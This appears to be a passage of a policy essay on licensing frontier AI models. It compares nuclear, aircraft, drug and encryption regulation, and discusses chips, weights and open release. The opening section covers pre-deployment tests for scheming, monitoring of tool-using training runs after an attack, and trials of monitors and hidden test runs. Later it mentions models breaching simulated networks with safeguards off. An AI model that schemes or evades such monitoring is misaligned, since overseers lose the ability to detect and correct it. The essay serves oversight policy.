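These objections are strong against requiring approval for every internal use, but weaker against rules for the most dangerous work. The coalition letter published by ARI calls for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and says companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. Stix and colleagues propose tests for scheming before internal use, limits on which employees may use a model, and confidential reports to government. They found similar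 restrictions on internal access in the rules for dangerous biological agents, so intrusive oversight of research is not new.

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how a narrower rule could work. The company now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A law could require the same of every large developer. Inspectors would then check whether monitoring was on and how staff responded to alerts, without having to decide when research becomes deployment. They would still need a way to detect training runs that developers had not declared.

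Trials could show whether such oversight is worthwhile. Independent examiners could run monitoring systems on stored records from several developers, without knowing which records contain incidents, and measure how many incidents the systems catch in time and how many false alarms they raise. A developer could hide a harmless test run to see whether its inspectors find it. Regulators could publish how many serious incidents began before release, and how many of those involved ordinary internal work rather than cybersecurity tests. If most began in such tests, rules for containing tests would deal with much of the problem. If incidents were frequent in ordinary work, there would be a stronger case for monitoring internal use more widely. If inspectors regularly missed hidden runs, a law on internal use would mainly restrain companies willing to obey it.

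## Nuclear technology, aircraft and medicines as models for licensing

Supporters of licensing often point out that governments already approve other dangerous products before sale. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested releasing new AI models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The June executive order ruled out mandatory approval, but in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a system similar to the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* reports that he puts the cost of satisfying the FDA at about $1 billion and wants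 AI companies to face at least as much scrutiny.

The comparison people choose affects the rules they propose. People who think of AI as a weapon will look for ways to keep it scarce, while those who think of it as a medicine will ask for trials. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that in Maas's account neither "critical strategic asset" nor "generally enabling technology" is strictly right or wrong, but each draws attention to different aspects of AI.

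Licensing for nuclear technology, aircraft and medicines relies on four features to different degrees. Regulators can count something that the dangerous product requires, they have a test with an agreed pass mark, the product changes slowly enough for test results to stay valid, and operators share information about accidents.

| Regime | Countable input | Stable test | Slow product change | Shared incident data |
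|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes: plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, for measuring material and checking reactors | Yes: reactors run for decades | Partly: power plants share data, but weapons programmes are secret |
| Aircraft | Not essential, though every aircraft is registered | Yes: design rules based on known failures | Mostly: significant changes need approval | Yes: investigators publish their findings |
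| Medicines | Not essential, because the maker needs approval to sell | Yes: trials with endpoints set in advance | Yes: the approved drug stays the same | Partly: many reports of side effects are voluntary |
| Frontier AI models | Chips, but not weights | Only for some dangers, and experts dispute the pass mark | No: new models appear within months | Little: developers still control most of the evidence |

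### Nuclear materials, chips and weights

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries have not diverted such material to weapons. Inspectors compare the amount a site should hold with the amount they measure:

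missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured stock

A site that starts with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 15 kg and ships 20 kg should have 55 kg left. If inspectors find only 47 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But measurements are never exact. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

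President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten that ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Inspections are only part of the explanation, since many countries relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before the 1991 Gulf War, while they were visiting the sites it had declared. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

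Vermeer argues that nuclear controls came to focus on physical things because secrecy was unreliable and nobody could reverse a leak. The closest physical equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer that wants to finish training in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs:

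10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

A data centre with 32,000 chips is expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so a government has a reasonable chance of finding it. But once trained, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed only eight high-end chips to run. Inspectors could look for large training sites, but they couldn't find every machine that could run a downloaded model.

An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that model weights have, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She notes that even researchers who favour controls on chips admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

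Chips are also less dependable than plutonium as an input to control. Physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, but if chips become four times as fast, the developer in the example needs only 8,000 of them. Better training methods reduce the number further. Companies can also get around export controls. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

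Critics of the nuclear comparison add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that countries disagree about its dangers. By contrast, governments had seen what happened at Hiroshima before they negotiated nuclear controls. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying the IAEA.

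Nuclear power plants offer a better precedent for overseeing developers. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant and keeps inspectors there permanently. The industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which power companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to examine members' plants and share lessons among them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends a similar body for AI, on the grounds that one company's accident can damage the whole industry. US public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

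AI developers have the same reason to cooperate, but they have more to lose by doing so. Most American power companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so a plant manager could explain a mistake to another company without helping a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The power companies also knew that the commission could shut down a plant, while no American regulator has an equivalent statutory power over frontier models.

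### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of nuclear technology. A new authority would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan never took effect. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

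Historians give several reasons for the failure, but there is no way to test which mattered most. Some of the work Hatz reviews attributes it to growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, their reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another study emphasises that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It contrasts the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two rivals supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

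A domestic licensing law doesn't need a rival's consent, so the collapse of Baruch's plan is no argument against one. But such a law can't stop developers abroad from publishing weights, and the plan's collapse is relevant to any international agreement that would try to. An agreement that banned powerful open models but let American companies keep selling closed ones would take away one of China's main advantages. Chinese officials could object to it for much the same reason as the Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan, even if the concern for safety were sincere.

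The 1946 negotiators also had less time than many Americans thought. According to Vermeer, US policymakers hoped to keep a monopoly by restricting nuclear information, and they held on to this approach for years after it became unrealistic. A country that leads in AI by only a few months has even less reason to put off negotiations until its position improves.

### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which rules apply. The manufacturer then shows that the design meets them, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA also approves the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. Significant design changes also need the agency's approval.

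This works largely because engineers know how aircraft fail. Metal cracks under repeated strain, engines swallow birds and sensors give false readings. FAA guidance says that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours to check, so engineers combine the known failure rates of its parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours:

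(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 ÷ 10,000,000,000

Two sensors would therefore meet the target, while one would miss it by a factor of 10,000.

AI developers can't yet make such a calculation. They have no table of failure rates for the parts of a model, and a model can fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Adding a second model to check the first helps less than adding a second sensor to an aircraft, because models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. If an AI law set a target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, no examiner could test whether a model met it.

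Much of what aircraft engineers know comes from accidents. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised it until the metal cracked. Other manufacturers used the published findings to improve their designs. Under international rules, investigators look for causes instead of assigning blame, and they normally publish a final report. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates separately from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA too. The FAA can then order every operator of an aircraft type to fix the fault.

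AI has nothing comparable. METR examined the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave it access. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would require developers to report serious incidents and give qualified examiners the access they need to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. These requirements don't depend on a reliable test of model safety, and they could help create one as investigators learn which failures recur.

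### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had designed MCAS to use one sensor at a time. It had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so it did not classify the failure as catastrophic or apply the strictest target. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

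The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of its certification work. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that this created conflicts of interest. Delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes, since the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer. But an agency that delegates still needs enough experts of its own to know which decisions to check. An AI regulator would find this especially hard, because developers understand their models best and can pay experts more than a government can. Licensing bills that rely on private verification organisations would create similar conflicts of interest if those organisations depended on developers for income.

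Boeing had also certified the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. Manufacturers may follow older rules for parts that change little. This spares them from repeating tests whose results still apply, but it encourages them to describe changes as small. AI developers would have the same incentive if major updates needed new approval and minor ones didn't, and they update their products far more often than Boeing does.

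The FAA was slow to ground the MAX after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, after China and the EU had acted, and the grounding lasted 20 months. Investigators had data from the flight recorders, and regulators knew where every aircraft was. A government could have a hosted AI model withdrawn just as completely, but it could not withdraw every copy of a model that people had downloaded.

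### Approval of medicines

American drug law put the burden of proof on manufacturers only gradually. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, tested food preservatives on volunteers from 1902 and concluded that makers should have to prove their products were safe. But the 1906 Food and Drugs Act he campaigned for mainly required honest labels. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

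Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept finding the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required makers to prove that their drugs worked. An AI law that treated a missed deadline as approval would have the same weakness that Kelsey had to work around.

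A company usually tests a new drug on a small group of people, then on some patients, and finally in larger trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company states beforehand which result, or endpoint, will count as success, such as fewer heart attacks within two years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which studies the FDA as a model for AI, says that the agency approves the test plans, can inspect a company's data and systems at will, and demands more evidence for riskier and more novel products.

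Drug companies cooperate with the FDA because they can't sell a drug without its approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes this control over market entry as the agency's greatest strength. The need for approval has also forced companies to do research they might otherwise have skipped, so doctors and competitors know far more about how drugs work. Doctors and insurers provide a second check, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for an approved drug they consider unhelpful.

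The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, and calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks the FDA's methods suit AI products with a particular use. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for an approval system for frontier AI. An examiner can test such a product by counting, for example, how many tumours it finds in a set of scans. A general-purpose model has no single result to test for, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. For these models, the AI Now Institute suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole system.

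This objection is strongest against a certificate that a model is "safe". A regulator could still set endpoints for a few specific dangers. For example, it could test how much a model adds to the risk of cyberattacks and forbid release above a set limit. But such a test would predict future harm less reliably than a drug trial does, because criminals search for ways around a model's safeguards and share what they find, while a drug stays the same and most diseases don't adapt to it.

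Tech Policy Press's *An FDA for AI?* notes that the burden of proof in AI often falls on the regulator instead of the developer. A law could shift that burden even if AI does not resemble a drug, for example by requiring the developer to show that its filters withstand a specified attack.

### Delayed cures and late recalls

Drug approval takes far too long to be a workable timetable for licensing AI models. The FDA now aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of receiving the application, but developers replace AI models within months. An analyst quoted by Sky News Arabia says that a medicine takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date within six months, though research and trials take up most of those ten years.

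Patients harmed by slow drug approval are harder to identify than those harmed by an approved drug, who can blame the FDA. Someone who dies before the agency approves a good drug may never have heard of it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* cites two critics of the FDA who argued in 2007 that fearful regulators demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves. The article also notes that the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, but these totals are weak evidence of delay because they depend on how many good applications companies submit. The FDA's critics have a better case from the late 1980s, when reviews took more than two years on average and AIDS patients protested that they couldn't wait.

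Congress responded in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. The AI Now Institute warns that the agency now has to account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees, which may give them influence over it. An AI licensing agency would need to work quickly and hire expensive staff, so lawmakers would be tempted to fund it the same way.

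The FDA has also approved drugs that turned out to be dangerous. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it. The AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. A regulator of hosted AI models could do better, because the developer would see misuse in its logs sooner than the FDA learns of a side effect from doctors' reports, and the developer could change the model for every user at once.

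### What a licensing law could borrow

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, borrows from several regimes. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level would require particular safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, after checking them against real incidents. The principle of stricter protections for greater hazards transfers easily to AI, and developers' own safety frameworks already use it. But six months is very little time to set the thresholds, which took decades of accidents and experiments to establish in the older regimes.

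The older regimes license organisations as well as products. An airline needs a certificate to operate even if the FAA has approved all its aircraft, and the FDA inspects the factories where companies make approved drugs. Advocates of licensing AI have mostly concentrated on the model, which changes fastest. A developer's security, monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents change more slowly, and inspectors could check them without an agreed test of what a model might do. The precedents therefore support licensing the few companies that train frontier models more strongly than they support certifying each model as safe. Approving individual models would fit best where examiners can measure a specific danger and the developer plans to publish the weights, since no regulator could undo a mistaken release.

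## Encryption and open-source software as precedents for open release

Advocates of open release, unlike advocates of licensing, cite encryption and open-source software as precedents. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up. Much of the internet now runs on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to encryption because both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and can protect as well as harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a model's weights are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since anyone can copy a file. Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but easy copying was only one of the reasons the encryption controls failed.

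### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With the ciphers used to encrypt most data, a longer key gives an eavesdropper more possible keys to try. A computer that tries a billion keys a second needs at most about 18 minutes to find a 40-bit key and about 2.3 years to find a 56-bit one. A 128-bit key could take about 10²² years.

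US law treated encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that sides with opponents of the controls, says that in the mid-1990s officials refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. Companies such as Microsoft and Lotus therefore made weaker versions for foreign customers. Others couldn't afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to Americans too.

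In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email and files. He offered it only to Americans, but copies soon spread around the world. US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

In April 1993, the White House proposed a compromise called key escrow. Telephone makers could install the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption, while two government agencies each kept half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. When the government asked for public comments, only 2 of 320 were favourable.

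In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that people could use the Clipper chip's encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls. Each call carried a block of data that helped investigators find the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one that was useless to investigators. The discovery did lasting damage to the Clipper chip's prospects, although the government promoted software versions of key escrow for several more years.

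### The Bernstein case and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, or even the academic paper describing it. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour by two votes to one.

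The opinion compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. It held that the licensing rules restrained speech unconstitutionally because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and no court could review a refusal. The majority called its ruling narrow and did not decide whether the Constitution also protects object code, the version a computer runs. The dissenting judge considered source code mainly a tool for controlling computers.

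In September 1999, the court withdrew the Bernstein ruling, which people often cite as proof that code is speech, to rehear the case. The government changed the export rules before the rehearing could take place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. In 2000, another appeals court decided in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were lawful.

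The government had meanwhile relaxed its controls in steps. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules. In 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without a licence. In September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all limits on retail products, and in January 2000 it issued the new rules. These also let people publish encryption source code online, although some restrictions on exports to foreign governments and sanctioned countries remained.

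### What the controls achieved

The controls did weaken the encryption that most people used. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2024) claims that 95% of secure web connections in the late 1990s could use only 512-bit RSA keys. RSA needs much longer keys than symmetric encryption does, and researchers publicly broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could download PGP, but most people used whatever their browser offered.

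The government therefore delayed strong encryption for ordinary users much more than for the criminals and foreign agents it was worried about. Developers also never fully removed the weak versions after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could therefore force some browsers to use the old export-grade keys.

### Why the controls failed

Customers could buy encryption outside the United States. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 survey that found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries, with quality comparable to American products. Governments tried to coordinate their controls, but the EU ended its internal controls in 2000, and the United States then relaxed its rules for EU members, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019).

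Encryption software also cost almost nothing to copy. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption source code but not a disk with the same code. The book had already sold more than 1,500 copies abroad, and anyone who bought it could type in the code.

Businesses needed encryption to sell things online, and American companies feared losing the market. A 1998 study by critics of the export controls projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Congress took the concern seriously, and a majority of the House eventually sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* also links Clinton's 1996 order to companies' complaints about lost sales.

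Jarvis and Martin conclude in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that industry's argument about growth was the decisive reason the government abandoned key escrow. However, just over a fifth of the 55 people they asked for interviews agreed, and their conclusion may not apply to the export controls.

Constitutional law probably mattered less than people often think. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but no final judgment forced it to end the controls.

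### Which reasons apply to AI

| Reason the controls failed | Closed models | Open weights | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply | Partly: few foreign services are comparable | Yes: Chinese developers publish strong models | Partly: China can train such models, but few other countries can |
| Cheap copying | No, unless someone steals the weights | Yes | No: a new developer needs its own chips and staff |
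| Commercial need | Yes, but a developer can still serve approved customers | Yes, for businesses that run their own models | Only for a few large companies |
| Constitutional law | Untested | Untested | Weak, since training a model does not publish it |

The failure of the encryption controls is weak evidence about how restrictions on closed models would fare. A company that exported an encryption program gave its customers a copy, whereas a developer that hosts a model keeps the weights. Users may still get past the model's safeguards, but they can't share the model the way PGP's users shared PGP.

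Training a frontier model takes far more resources than writing a cipher. Bernstein's encryption code filled fewer than four printed pages. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. A government can therefore find and regulate most frontier developers, which it could never do with people writing ciphers.

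This advantage shrinks over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If chip prices stay the same, a model that costs $400 million to train today would cost $50 million in two years. Restrictions can also increase foreign supply. After the United States kept the power to deny other countries its GPS signal, Europe, though allied with the United States, built its own system, Galileo.

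The encryption precedent applies best to published weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports an argument that people would evade export controls on general-purpose models just as they pirate software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that governments should regulate hardware instead. Regulating hardware would do little about models people have already downloaded.

The legal precedent is weaker because people can read source code, while weights are more like object code, and the Bernstein judges did not decide whether object code is protected speech. A researcher who publishes weights to explain an experiment has a better free-speech argument than a company that publishes them to win customers. Export law may help both, since Harvard Law Review notes that it generally exempts software already widely available. A law that required a licence to publish weights would be easier to defend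 if it set a firm deadline and let a court review refusals promptly, which the encryption rules did not.

### Encryption protects, while a model can also attack

The good results of free access to encryption don't show that free access to capable models would turn out as well. Encryption gives the defender a mathematical advantage. Each extra bit in an ordinary key doubles an attacker's work but adds almost none for the user, so honest users are safer when everyone has the best cipher. The effect of giving everyone the best model for finding software flaws depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

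Encryption can also help criminals hide their messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files. But the gangs have to break into the computers by other means, whereas an AI model can carry out the break-in itself. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards off.

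### How open-source software gets repaired

Open-source software is the basis for a different argument, that publication makes a product safer. Someone reads the code, notices a flaw and reports it to the maintainers, who fix it. Other programmers check the fix, and users install the new version. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond stated the idea as a rule that, with enough people looking at the code, every bug will be easy for someone to fix.

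Publishing code allows outsiders to find its flaws but doesn't ensure that they will, because people with the time and skill still have to examine it. In 2014 a Google engineer reviewing the code of OpenSSL, which much of the web used for encryption, found a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from servers. A Finnish security company independently found the same flaw, which became known as Heartbleed. The faulty code had been public for two years, and OpenSSL had only one full-time developer. The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had gone unnoticed in public code for much longer.

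Attackers can also hide malicious code in open projects. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to some computers took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door that a trusted contributor had planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Freund found it before most users had installed the affected version, and the open code helped him and others investigate. But the contributor had hidden much of the attack in test files that looked like damaged data, which reviewers had no reason to read.

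Model weights are harder to inspect than source code. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years, and the reader would still not know how the model behaves. Open weights let more researchers study a model, but nobody can yet check the weights line by line as they would a program.

Outside testing doesn't always require publication. Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip by experimenting with government hardware, without seeing its classified cipher. Structured access could give outside researchers similar opportunities to test AI models.

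Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines and check that the rest of the program still works. To fix a model, a developer usually has to train it further, which may change its behaviour in other ways. The fix also doesn't reach old copies, which criminals may prefer to keep.

### What the precedents support

Neither encryption nor open-source software has all four features that helped governments license nuclear technology, aircraft and medicines.

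| Technology | Countable input | Stable test | Slow product change | Shared incident data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No: ordinary computers can run it | Yes: key length, and years of public attempts to break a cipher | Yes: a good cipher lasts for decades | Yes: cryptographers publish flaws |
| Open-source software | No | Partly: testers can look for known kinds of flaw | No, but users can install fixes | Yes: public catalogues list flaws |
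| Open-weight frontier models | Chips for training, but nothing for copies | Only for some dangers | No: new models appear within months, and fixes don't reach old copies | Little |

Encryption shows that controls need more than a stable test to work. Officials could measure the length of a key exactly, but they could not count or recall copies of a program. A regulator with a perfect test for dangerous models would face the same problem once a model was published.

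Open-source software depends on shared information about flaws and on users who install fixes. This is a good argument for publishing safety tools, test methods, incident reports, and the weights of models whose misuse defenders can handle. It doesn't show that publishing a dangerous model would make it safe.

The encryption controls also lacked a way to end once they stopped being useful. US export rules allowed exceptions for other software that was publicly available or that foreigners could already get elsewhere, but the Ninth Circuit noted that these exceptions did not cover encryption. Companies therefore needed licences for products similar to those their foreign competitors already sold. A law that restricts AI models could include such an exception, ending a restriction when independent tests find the same dangerous capability in a model that anyone can download.
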